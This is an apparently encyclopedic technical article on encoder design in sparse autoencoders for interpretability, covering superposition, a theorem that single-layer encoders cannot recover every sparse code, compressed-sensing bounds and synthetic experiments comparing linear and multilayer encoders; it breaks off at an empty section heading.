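# Nonlinear and Linear Encoders in Sparse Autoencoders

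## What the encoder of a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts a person can understand. Its encoder turns a vector of numbers from inside the larger network into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the active features. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by the computations inside them.

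Almost every SAE in use has a single-layer encoder. Some researchers argue that one layer is too weak for the task and have tried encoders with more layers or several steps of computation. Their results are mixed, partly because an SAE can be good in several different senses.

### Activations and superposition

When a language model processes text, each of its layers holds a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token (a word or part of a word). In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the activation has 768 entries. Most entries do not stand for one recognisable thing. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

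The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as the text being in Korean. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. A space of M dimensions can hold only M mutually perpendicular directions, but O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) point out in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that it can hold exponentially more if they only need to be nearly perpendicular. Directions that overlap interfere with one another, but a network can tolerate this as long as few features are active at the same time.

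In symbols, the hypothesis is

x ≈ Ds

where x is the activation, with M entries, and D is a matrix with N columns, one direction per feature, N being larger than M. The vector s is the code. It gives the strength of each feature on this input, and at most K of its N entries differ from zero.

Multiplying s by D gives x. Recovering s from x is much harder, because there are fewer equations than unknowns and infinitely many codes produce the same activation. Only the requirement that s be sparse can single one out, and only if the columns of D do not overlap too much. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) warn against the common mistake of assuming that if a network represents its concepts linearly, a linear map can recover them. In practice D is also unknown, so an SAE has to learn the directions and how to find the code at the same time.

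### The standard encoder and its training

The standard SAE consists of two equations:

f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = D̂f(x) + c

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix W with one row per feature, adds a bias b, and applies a simple function σ that sets most entries to zero. The result f(x) is the SAE's estimate of the code. The decoder is linear. Its columns D̂ form the learned dictionary, which training should bring close to the true directions D, and c is another bias. Training adjusts all of these to reduce a loss, in the classic version

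L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second sums the absolute strengths of the features, and a larger λ makes the code sparser. Training could lower the second term without making the code sparser by shrinking every strength and lengthening every column of D̂ to match, so researchers commonly fix the columns at length one.

Ideally, the training penalty would be the number of active features, but a count has no useful gradient. The penalty therefore uses the sum of their strengths instead, which causes shrinkage, a systematic underestimate of how strong the active features are. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, introduces a new encoder designed mainly to remove shrinkage.

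Sparse coding, a much older method, minimises a loss of the same form but searches for the best code separately for each input. The SAE replaces that search with a single learned function, the encoder, which it applies to all inputs. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) therefore defines an SAE as an amortised solution to the sparse coding problem. The amortisation gap is how much worse the encoder's code is than the best sparse code. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic search methods before choosing a learned encoder. They chose it because it scaled to the 8 billion activations they trained on, and because they worried that a search might be "too strong" and recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

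### Why an encoder with a ReLU counts as linear

The function σ is not linear, and O'Neill and colleagues more carefully write "linear-nonlinear". The looser name refers to the way the encoder scores features. The score of feature i is one dot product plus a constant,

zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ

with wᵢ the i-th row of W. Substituting x = Ds shows what goes into it:

zᵢ = sᵢ(wᵢ·dᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ sⱼ(wᵢ·dⱼ) + bᵢ

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with wᵢ. Suppose wᵢ equals dᵢ, the dot product of dᵢ and dⱼ is 0.3, and feature j is active with strength 5 while feature i is absent. Ignoring the bias, feature i then scores 1.5. A threshold of 1.5 suppresses this false activation, but it also suppresses feature i when it is present alone with strength 1. Subtracting 1.5 only on inputs where j is active would solve the problem. A standard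 encoder cannot do this because it computes all scores in parallel from x, and no score depends on whether another feature is active. Training can reduce the overlap between wᵢ and dⱼ, but when there are more features than dimensions, it generally cannot do so for all the other features at once.

The common variants differ only in what happens after the scoring.

| Encoder | Treatment of the scores |
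|---|---|
| ReLU | keeps positive scores and sets the rest to zero |
| JumpReLU | keeps scores above a threshold learned separately for each feature |
| Gated | tests whether a feature is on, and estimates its strength separately |
| TopK | keeps the k largest scores on each input |
| BatchTopK | keeps the largest scores across a batch of inputs, so that k holds on average |

The gated encoder also uses one dot product per feature, wᵢ·x, although it has two paths. One path switches feature i on if wᵢ·x + aᵢ is positive, and the other sets its strength to the positive part of zᵢ = exp(rᵢ)wᵢ·x + bᵢ. The paths differ only in the rescaling rᵢ and their biases. Solving the first condition for zᵢ shows that the feature is on exactly when zᵢ exceeds bᵢ − exp(rᵢ)aᵢ, so the encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU with that threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the result as a "single-layer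 linear encoder". If the two paths had separate directions, the encoder would compute two dot products per feature, but no feature would influence another's score.

In a TopK encoder, whether feature i survives depends on the other features, because their scores may push it out of the top k. But TopK compares the scores only after they are final. If a strong feature has inflated the score of an absent neighbour, TopK will keep the neighbour and may drop a weaker feature that is present. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) classes gated, TopK and JumpReLU encoders as improvements to the architecture. They change how training goes and how sparse the code is, but not how features are scored.

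People still build SAEs this way. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) presents a suite of SAEs for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For the two smaller models, the suite covers every layer at three places: the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output), the attention outputs, and the multilayer perceptron outputs. Every encoder is σ(Wx + b), where σ is a JumpReLU. He and colleagues chose JumpReLU because earlier work had found it slightly better than the gated and TopK versions. They do not list a deeper encoder among the options they considered.

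### Encoders with more layers or more steps

The smallest change is to replace the encoder's single layer with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary network with at least one hidden layer, and keep the same decoder. With one hidden layer, the encoder becomes σ(W₂σ(W₁x)). A hidden unit can respond to the presence of feature j and lower the score of feature i, which is the correction missing in the example above. The encoder still computes the code in a single pass. Because the decoder is linear, each feature keeps one fixed direction in activation space, and a researcher can still steer the model by adding that direction to an activation. However, researchers can no longer explain why a feature fired by inspecting a single vector wᵢ, and the encoder takes more compute to train and run.

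A deep SAE changes the decoder as well. In *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, Abraham (2025) placed the sparse layer between ordinary dense layers. In one version, an activation of GPT-2 Small passes through 1,536 units, then 24,576 sparse features, then 1,536 units again before reconstruction. This gives the SAE more freedom to rebuild the activation from few features, but a feature no longer represents a fixed direction, since its effect on the output depends on which other features are active. A commenter on Abraham's post noted that this SAE has three nonlinearities where the normal design has one, which makes it harder to trace how features in one layer of a model produce features in the next. Abraham agreed but thought this might be worthwhile if the features turned out to be more meaningful.

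Iterative encoders go back to the search of sparse coding. They keep the linear decoder and refine the code for each input over several steps. One standard algorithm, ISTA (the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, of which FISTA is a faster form), starts from s = 0 and, for codes without negative entries, repeats

s ← ReLU(s + ηD̂ᵀ(x − D̂s) − ηλ)

where η is a step size. The difference x − D̂s is the part of the activation that the present code has not yet explained, so each feature gets its score from what the others have left over. With s = 0 the first step reduces to ReLU(ηD̂ᵀx − ηλ), which is a standard encoder with W = ηD̂ᵀ and one shared bias. A standard encoder can thus be seen as a search that stops after one step, though with weights that training is free to improve.

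Matching pursuit greedily picks the feature that best fits the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. An iterative encoder can use a dictionary that an ordinary SAE has already learned, or one learned together with the encoder. The main drawback is speed, since matching pursuit needs a separate round for each selection. There are also hybrids such as LISTA, which turns a fixed number of ISTA steps into the layers of a trained network and so runs in a single pass.

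### Four ways for an SAE to be good

Researchers have often judged SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations for a given sparsity. *SAEBench* (2025) introduced a suite of tests for SAEs on language models in response to the known limits of this measure. Comparisons between encoders depend on four qualities, and an encoder can do well on one and badly on another.

Reconstruction is the easiest to measure. The normalised error is the squared error of x̂ divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than that guess. Explained variance is one minus the normalised error. Both measures mean little without L0, the average number of active features per input, because a code with more active features can generally reconstruct more. Some researchers also put x̂ back into the language model and record how much its predictions worsen.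 Dead features, which never or almost never activate, waste part of the dictionary, and encoders differ in how many they leave. The definition of a dead feature varies. Abraham counted a feature as dead after 1.5 million inputs without activation, while Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, counted features that activate with a frequency below one in a million.

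Low reconstruction error is poor evidence that an SAE has recovered the true features, because other features can achieve it too. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more frequent than others, as seems to be the case in real models, four kinds of SAE all reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the frequent ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four have standard encoders, so the experiment does not show how a stronger encoder would perform.

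The common measure of recovery is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To compute it, researchers pair each learned feature with a true one so that the pairs agree as closely as possible, then average the agreement. A perfect score is 1. O'Neill and colleagues correlate the learned strengths with the true ones, which tests the encoder, and separately compare the learned directions with the true ones, which tests the dictionary. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the name MCC only for the comparison of directions and checks separately whether features fire on the right inputs, since an SAE could have every direction right and still fire on the wrong ones. Both versions require knowing the true features, which in practice restricts MCC to synthetic data. A high score there carries over to a language model only if the model's features resemble the synthetic ones.

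For real models, researchers usually use interpretability scores. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) have a language model read passages on which a feature activates and write an explanation of the feature. A language model then predicts from the explanation alone how strongly the feature activates on other passages, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Other papers report the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions or a related measure called F1, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable. A feature can score well even if it reflects nothing the network learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on language models with random weights yield features about as interpretable as those from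 trained models.

Whether the network uses a feature is a causal question, so testing it requires an intervention. Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that activates on apostrophes and found that the model's prediction of a following "s" dropped the most, which is consistent with the model using that feature to complete words like "let's". Good reconstruction can't establish this, because the SAE's training loss doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activations. Interventions are not conclusive either. One test swaps feature values between "Paris" and "Tokyo" and checks that the model places Paris in Japan without changing the language it gives for the city's inhabitants. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs whose dictionary directions were forced to stay close to random starting values did as well on this test as fully trained SAEs. A successful edit shows that changing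 a set of directions can change the model's output, but not that the model uses each of those directions individually in its computation.

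## Why one linear layer cannot recover every sparse code

More data or a better optimiser can shrink the part of the amortisation gap that comes from poorly trained weights, but another part has a different cause. O'Neill and colleagues presented a theorem at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning showing that if there are more features than dimensions, and at least two features can be active together, no choice of weights lets a standard encoder return the correct code on every input. It is less clear how much this matters in practice, since the theorem requires exact strengths on every possible input and most uses of an SAE require less.

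### When recovery is possible

A failure to recover a code shows a weakness in the encoder only if another method could recover it. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies when such recovery is possible. If at most K of N features are active and D is suitable, the number of dimensions M only has to be on the order of K log(N/K) for x = Ds to determine s exactly. Basis pursuit is one method that then finds s. It picks the code with the smallest sum of absolute strengths among all those that reproduce x.

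A standard condition for D to be suitable is the restricted isometry property. D has this property of order r, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Dh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

for every vector h with at most r nonzero entries. In words, D roughly preserves the length of every sparse vector. Two codes with at most K active features each can differ in at most 2K entries. If both produced the same activation, D would send their difference to zero, and the property of order 2K with δ below 1 rules this out. Each activation then has only one K-sparse explanation. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites a stronger result by Candès: if δ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, basis pursuit finds that explanation, and small amounts of noise in x cause only small errors in s.

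Random matrices have the property with high probability once M reaches the order given above. A language model's dictionary is not random, and researchers cannot check whether it has the property because they don't know the dictionary. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, caution that a recovery guarantee applies to a trained network only if the network's dictionary has the property the guarantee needs. The theory still gives a standard to compare encoders against. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) described compressed-sensing algorithms as in principle much more powerful than its own small network, which had to recover features with a single layer.

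### The theorem and its proof

The theorem of O'Neill and colleagues states that an SAE with a linear-nonlinear encoder has an amortisation gap greater than zero if any K features can be active together (with K ≥ 2), D has the restricted isometry property, and K log(N/K) ≤ M < N.

The proof uses the N × N matrix G = WD. If we ignore the bias for now, the encoder's scores are Wx = WDs = Gs. The entry Gᵢⱼ is therefore the amount that feature j, active with strength 1, adds to the score of feature i. We assume the encoder is always right.

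1. Activate feature i alone with strength 1. Its score is Gᵢᵢ, and the encoder must return 1, so Gᵢᵢ = 1.
2. Activate features i and j together, each with strength 1. The score of feature i is now 1 + Gᵢⱼ. The encoder must still return 1, so Gᵢⱼ = 0.
3. Since any two features can be active together, every entry of G off the diagonal is zero. G is the N×N identity matrix, which has rank N. (The rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix's output.)
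4. But G is the product of W and D, and everything that passes through D has only M dimensions. The rank of G is therefore at most M, which is less than N. This is a contradiction, so the encoder cannot always be right.

None of these steps uses the restricted isometry property. The theorem assumes it to ensure that a better method exists, so the failure is due to the encoder rather than the problem. The theorem requires K to be at least 2 because of the second step. If only one feature were ever active, the off-diagonal entries could be negative, the ReLU would remove the negative scores, and one layer could succeed. O'Neill and colleagues also allow negative strengths and require the encoder to output their absolute values. The encoder fails even on the easier task used here, where strengths are non-negative.

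O'Neill and colleagues state without proof that the theorem extends to encoders with a bias. The proof is short if the encoder must recover every magnitude. When feature i is active alone, a strength of 1 requires Gᵢᵢ + bᵢ = 1, and a strength of 2 requires 2Gᵢᵢ + bᵢ = 2. Both equations hold only if Gᵢᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = 0, which is the case without a bias.

TopK has the same limitation, although O'Neill and colleagues don't discuss it. A TopK encoder doesn't change the scores it keeps, so when features i and j are both active, it must keep both scores and both must be exact. The equations in steps 1 and 2 therefore still hold and lead to the same contradiction. The argument also covers JumpReLU and gated encoders.

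### An example in the plane

Take three features in two dimensions, with directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ of length 1 at angles of 120° to one another. The dot product of any two different directions is −0.5. Suppose that at most two features are active at a time, with non-negative strengths. For the code s = (1, 0.2, 0) the activation is x = d₁ + 0.2d₂, and its dot products with the three directions are

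z₁ = 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9

z₂ = 0.2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.3

z₃ = −0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.6

An encoder with W = Dᵀ and a ReLU returns (0.9, 0, 0), which misses feature 2 and slightly underestimates feature 1. Yet the scores before the ReLU are enough to recover s exactly. Subtracting the lowest score, −0.6, from all three gives (1.5, 0.3, 0), and dividing by 1.5 gives s = (1, 0.2, 0).

Subtracting the lowest score works on every allowed input. If T is the sum of the three strengths, the score of feature i is 1.5sᵢ − 0.5T, so all three scores contain the same unwanted term, −0.5T. At least one feature is absent, and its score is exactly −0.5T. No score can be lower, so the lowest score is always the right amount to subtract. Which score is lowest changes from input to input, so the correction is not a fixed linear function of x, and a single layer cannot apply it. But a hidden layer of six ReLU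 units, one for each difference zᵢ − zⱼ, gives a second layer with a ReLU enough information to compute all three strengths exactly.

Other weights for the single layer would not help, since the theorem covers all of them. A TopK encoder that keeps two scores and applies no ReLU would return (0.9, −0.3, 0). It picks the right two features here but gets both strengths wrong, and one has the wrong sign.

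The limit of two active features is essential. Shi and colleagues point out that three evenly spread directions sum to zero, so an input with all three features equally active gives the same activation as an input with none, and no encoder, however powerful, could tell them apart. Strengths must also be non-negative. Otherwise, since d₁ + d₂ = −d₃, the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) would give the same activation.

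### Finding which features are active

Someone who wants to know whether a feature is present may not care whether its strength is 0.9 or 1. For this easier task, one layer with a threshold is sometimes enough. Let μ be the largest absolute overlap (dot product) between two different directions in D, and suppose that the K active features have strengths between a and b. With W = Dᵀ, an absent feature receives interference from K others and scores at most Kμb. An active feature receives interference from K − 1 others and scores at least a − (K − 1)μb. A threshold that separates them exists if

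(2K − 1)μ < a/b

so that the weakest active feature still scores higher than any absent one. Vompa expresses the condition in a more general form, in which the largest interference on an absent feature must be smaller than the weakest strength minus the largest interference on an active feature. The inequality above follows from putting in the worst possible overlaps.

The condition is very strict at the sizes researchers work with. In their language-model experiment, O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,896 features on GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, and their multilayer encoder's code had about 31 active features per input. With K = 31, μ would have to be below 1/61, or 0.016, even if all the active features were equally strong. No dictionary of this size can meet that requirement, because the Welch bound, a lower limit on the largest overlap among N directions in M dimensions,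 is about 0.035 here. Even a dictionary that reached this limit would satisfy the condition only up to K = 14. For random directions, the largest overlap would be about 0.21, and the condition would hold only up to K = 2.

The condition guarantees success even on the worst input, where every active feature interferes as much as it can and always in the harmful direction, so an encoder that does not meet it may still succeed. A better choice of W than Dᵀ might also avoid most of the interference.

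### Linearly represented and linearly accessible

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) study how much a better W could help. They distinguish between two properties of features. Features are linearly represented if the activation is a weighted sum of their directions, x = Ds. They are linearly accessible if each feature i has one fixed vector wᵢ whose dot product with the activation, wᵢ·x, is close to the true strength sᵢ on every sparse input.

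With few features, the second claim can follow from the first. Suppose that "cat" and "happy" have overlapping directions in a plane. A linear encoder can read "cat" using a vector perpendicular to the "happy" direction. "Happy" then has no effect on the output, which, after rescaling, equals the strength of "cat" exactly. This method generally fails when there are more features than dimensions.

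Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions keep the error below a tolerance ε on every input with at most K active features and strengths between −1 and 1. On the order of K² log N dimensions are enough. If every overlap is smaller than ε/K, the total interference from K features cannot exceed ε. Random directions have overlaps below μ once there are about (log N)/μ² dimensions, and setting μ = ε/K gives the factor K².

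They also proved that no choice of W does much better, because any W needs at least on the order of (K²/log K) log(N/K) dimensions. The proof is an approximate version of the rank argument above. The matrix WD has rank at most M, and if the reading is accurate, its diagonal entries are near 1. A theorem by Alon shows that such a matrix must have a large off-diagonal entry if its rank is low. Garg and colleagues apply this to every sufficiently large subset of the features and find that each contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/K. Turán's theorem on graphs then implies that at least one feature receives this much interference from 2K others. At least K of these shift its score in the same direction, so an input with exactly K of them active produces an error greater than ε.

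Garg and colleagues show that the bound still holds, up to a constant, for an easier task in which features are either on or off and each reader only has to separate the two cases with a fixed threshold. Adding a bias and an increasing function such as a ReLU doesn't change the bound. So in the worst case, a standard ReLU encoder cannot identify the active features unless the number of dimensions grows almost as fast as the square of K. Their result does not cover TopK, whose cut-off depends on the input, and they leave open whether the bound holds for readers with two layers.

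Sparse search needs only on the order of K log(N/K) dimensions to recover K active concepts out of N, which grows roughly in proportion to K. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. By these estimates, a typical language model with 4,096 dimensions has enough for nonlinear recovery but too few for linear recovery.

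These figures assume that every unknown constant in the formulas is one, so they show how the requirements scale but are not thresholds for a real model. The formal lower bound of Garg and colleagues applies only if ε exceeds √5·K^(3/2)/√N, which is about 2.2 for these numbers. A tolerance that large is useless because strengths never exceed 1. The constants can also be large. With a tolerance of 0.5, the explicit formula in their random construction requires more than 2 million dimensions, although a million would be enough to give every concept its own.

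### Typical inputs

Worst-case results can misrepresent average performance. The simplest example, which Shi and colleagues discuss, stores two features in opposite directions along one dimension, so the activation is x = s₁ − s₂. ReLU(x) recovers the first feature exactly and ReLU(−x) the second, unless both are active. The theorem applies because an encoder fails on inputs where both are active. But if each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, both are active on only one input in 10,000. As the features become rarer, the share of their variance that the ReLU encoders leave unexplained goes to zero. Without the ReLU, even the best linear encoder leaves at least half of the variance unexplained.

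For larger dictionaries, the worst case differs from the typical case because of how interference adds up. Random directions in M dimensions have overlaps of typical size 1/√M. If K overlaps shift a score in the same direction, the total interference is about K/√M. If their signs are random, most of it cancels and the total is about √(K/M). Keeping the total below a fixed tolerance takes a number of dimensions proportional to K² in the worst case and to K in the typical case.

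A rough calculation for a model the size of GPT-2 Small, rather than an experiment, gives a sense of scale. It assumes random directions, equally strong active features and W = Dᵀ. With 31 active features and 768 dimensions, the typical interference is √(31/768), or about 0.2 of a feature's strength. Interference this small matters because there are many candidate features. The largest of 16,896 such values averages at most √(2 ln 16,896) ≈ 4.4 times the typical size, or about 0.89. Active features score about 1, give or take 0.2, so some absent features score higher than some active ones. Under a normal approximation, a threshold of 0.7 would miss about 2 of the 31 active features and wrongly include about 4 absent ones.

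That is a fairly good result for a single layer, but it depends on the features being equally strong. A feature with a fifth of the others' strength would score about 0.2, and around 2,700 absent features would score higher. Real dictionaries may be better than random ones because training can adapt W to the features that occur together, or worse because the directions of related features may overlap much more.

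Vompa turned this kind of reasoning into a guarantee. For a fixed set of K active features, random directions and no noise, the interference on every feature stays below ε with probability at least 1 − p if

M ≥ (2K/ε²) ln(2N/p)

For 31 active features out of 16,896, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 3,700 dimensions, which is sufficient but may not be necessary. Vompa also simulated the problem with 2 to 24 active features, up to 4,096 total features and up to 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials per setting. A normal approximation predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare.

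The guarantee is weaker than that of compressed sensing. One layer will probably work for a given set of active features, whereas basis pursuit with a suitable dictionary works for all sets at once. The encoder could still fail on an unusual combination of features while its average score stays almost unchanged.

### Earlier proofs that one layer can succeed

Two older papers proved that a single-layer encoder can recover sparse codes, which seems to conflict with the theorem. *Sparse coding and autoencoders* (Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017) studies a ReLU encoder whose rows are each within a small distance δ of the true directions. It draws the active strengths at random from a range of positive values with mean m and sets every bias to −2mK(δ + μ). The bias's magnitude is twice the highest average interference that an absent feature can receive. If the overlaps are small enough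 and the weakest features are strong enough, the encoder activates the right features with high probability. The simulations used up to 4,096 features in 100 dimensions, but at most about two were active on any input.

In *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018) prove one result that allows many more active features. They assume that strengths can be positive or negative and average zero, and their encoder keeps only scores whose absolute value exceeds half the smallest possible strength. The encoder then finds the active features and their signs with high probability, even when K is as large as about M/log M. For non-negative strengths, which most SAEs use, their proof allows K to grow only in proportion to 1/δ². They call this limit "rather restrictive" and suggest it might come from their method of analysis.

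Both papers are consistent with the theorem, as O'Neill and colleagues explain in an appendix. They prove that the encoder finds the right features on most inputs drawn from a particular distribution, whereas the theorem rules out an encoder that returns the right strengths on all inputs. The bias in the ReLU encoder illustrates the difference, because the negative number that keeps absent features at zero also lowers the strength of every active one.

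The older results also assume that the weights are already close to the true dictionary. Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent with unlimited data moves the weights from there to within a small distance of the true directions. Rangamani and colleagues show that the training gradient is almost zero near the true dictionary, so training changes the weights little once they are there. It is unknown whether SAEs trained on language models ever get that close, and the low recovery in the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues shows that ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

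## Multilayer encoders on synthetic data with known features

O'Neill and colleagues used artificial data with known features to measure how much a second layer helps on typical inputs, since a proof that one layer must fail on some inputs doesn't establish this. A multilayer encoder outperformed the standard one when they supplied either the true codes or the true dictionary. When each method had to learn its encoder and dictionary together, as an SAE for a language model must, most of the advantage in inferring the codes disappeared.

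### The data and the methods

Most experiments used N = 16 features in M = 8 dimensions, with exactly K = 3 active in each example. O'Neill and colleagues drew the strengths of the active features from a standard normal distribution and computed the activation as x = Ds, without noise. With random feature directions at these sizes, each activation can almost certainly be written as a combination of three features in only one way, so a good enough search can find that combination given the dictionary D.

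The experiments compared the standard encoder, an MLP encoder with one hidden layer of up to 1,024 units, and sparse coding by gradient descent. A fourth method, inference-time optimisation (ITO), kept a trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with a search. The main runs had no biases. Adding them made no significant difference, except that the MLP's MCC fell and its codes became sparser.

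Normally distributed strengths are negative half the time, and an encoder that ends in a ReLU can't output a negative number. Even an encoder that returned every positive strength exactly, and zero otherwise, would have a code MCC of about 0.73 on these data, not 1. This limit affects the standard encoder and the MLP equally, so the difference between their scores is more informative than either score.

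### Training on the true codes

In the easiest setting, O'Neill and colleagues trained the encoders directly on the true codes, maximising the cosine similarity between output and target. With no dictionary to learn, the experiment isolates what each encoder can compute. The final MCC of the MLP with 1,024 hidden units was about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder's, and wider MLPs did better than narrower ones.

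The widest MLP is large for a problem with eight inputs. By the operation counts in the paper's appendix, it needs about 96 times as much computation per example as the SAE, while an MLP with 32 hidden units needs about 3.5 times as much. Wide MLPs learn in fewer steps, but each step takes more computation. The two effects roughly cancel, so all the MLPs overtook the standard encoder's final score after about the same total training computation. Past that point, more training does not improve the standard encoder's score, which has levelled off.

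O'Neill and colleagues repeated this experiment at a larger size, with 1,000 features (20 active at a time) in 200 dimensions and 500,000 examples. The gap was slightly wider than before. MLPs with 256, 512 and 1,024 hidden units all overtook the standard encoder at about 3 × 10¹⁴ floating-point operations. They used roughly 1.3 to 3.6 times as much compute per example as the SAE, a much lower ratio than before, because the hidden layer was no longer so large compared with the code.

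This larger run is good evidence that the limits of a single-layer encoder persist at larger sizes. But it used the true codes as targets, which nobody has for a language model, so neither the gap nor the compute threshold applies to ordinary SAE training.

### Training with the true dictionary

In the next setting, the encoders were trained on activations alone, with the true directions as the decoder's columns, to minimise the reconstruction error ‖x − Df(x)‖². The MLPs' final MCC was nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder's. MLPs with 32 and 256 hidden units reached similar scores, although the wider one improved faster at first.

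ITO did best. It started from the SAE's codes and improved them in steps for each input. The MLP recovered part of what the standard encoder missed, but less than ITO did.

O'Neill and colleagues include a sparsity penalty in the loss they give for ITO, but not in the loss for the two trained encoders. If they trained the encoders this way, only the ReLU pushed their codes towards sparsity. Many wrong codes also reconstruct an activation perfectly, so part of ITO's lead may come from the penalty and not from the search.

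### Learning the codes and the dictionary together

In the realistic setting, the methods are given neither the codes nor the dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues used 2,048 examples, half for training and half for testing, and ran each method five times for 100,000 steps. The standard encoder, ITO and the MLPs reached similar code MCCs, with the MLPs slightly ahead. Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the others and used about as much computation as an MLP with 256 hidden units.

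The methods differed more clearly in the dictionaries they learned. Both the MLPs and sparse coding learned directions that matched the true ones about 10% better than the SAE's did. In a separate analysis of the decoder weights, O'Neill and colleagues found that SAEs had many strongly overlapping columns when their number of learned features differed from the true number. The overlaps were weaker for the MLPs.

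The codes improve less partly because an encoder can only describe an activation with the dictionary it has. Suppose that feature 1's column has drifted from d₁ to d₁ + 0.3d₂, ignoring the rescaling to length one, while feature 2's column is correct. If both features are active with strength 1, the activation is d₁ + d₂. The exact decomposition is 1 times the first column plus 0.7 times the second, so even a perfect encoder underestimates feature 2. This explanation fits later experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, in which search on an SAE's frozen dictionary brought no consistent gain.

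Encoder errors can also cause errors in the dictionary. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, stress that inference and dictionary learning are coupled during training, because the inferred codes determine how the dictionary changes. Gradient descent moves column j in proportion to fⱼ(x)(x − x̂), the strength assigned to feature j times the reconstruction error. Suppose only feature j is active on an input, and the encoder gets its strength right but also activates feature i by mistake, with strength c. If both columns are correct, the reconstruction error is −cdᵢ, so training pushes column j away from dᵢ even though column j was already correct. An MLP that suppresses the false activation also prevents this unwanted change to column j.

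This mechanism would explain why the MLPs learned better dictionaries, though O'Neill and colleagues did not test it directly. It also suggests training the dictionary with an MLP and then finding the codes by some other method, which they did not try.

Overfitting is one possible reason why a better dictionary did not give the MLPs clearly better codes. An MLP with 256 hidden units has 6,144 encoder weights here, compared with 128 in the standard encoder, and the training set contains only 8,192 numbers (1,024 activations with eight entries each). An MLP could therefore fit the training codes well enough to learn a good dictionary but still generalise poorly to the test examples.

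### Other sizes and uneven features

O'Neill and colleagues then varied the number of features and dimensions, with three or nine features active. When the methods had to learn everything, MLPs and standard encoders performed about equally, though the MLPs did slightly better as the number of dimensions grew. Sparse coding beat the SAE almost everywhere. Its lead was largest where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible, as one would expect if the SAE were missing codes that a better method could find.

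Wider hidden layers did help in another test, with three combinations of N, M and K. Both code and dictionary MCC rose roughly in line with the width, then dropped slightly at 512 units. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the drop to underfitting, since they trained every MLP for the same 50,000 steps. A comparison that uses a single width or a short training run could understate what an MLP can do.

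In the main experiments, all features were equally common. Further runs used a Zipf distribution, in which a feature's weight is inversely proportional to its rank, so the most common of 16 features has 16 times the weight of the rarest. The weights affected both how often features were active and how strong they were.

| What the method is given | Approximate MCC, equal features | Approximate MCC, Zipf features |
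|---|---|---|
| True codes (MLPs) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| True dictionary (best method) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neither (range across methods) | 0.7–0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |

Uneven feature frequencies made the task easier when the true codes or the true dictionary was known, but harder when neither was, probably because the rare features appear in too few of the 1,024 training examples for any method to learn their directions. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, although sparse coding's lead shrank. The MLPs overtook the standard encoder at about the same amount of computation as before.

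In the column for equal features, scores are higher when the methods receive no help than when the encoders train on the true codes, even though the task is harder without help. The settings use different losses, so their absolute scores are not comparable, and only differences within a row are very informative about the encoders.

### How far the baseline matters

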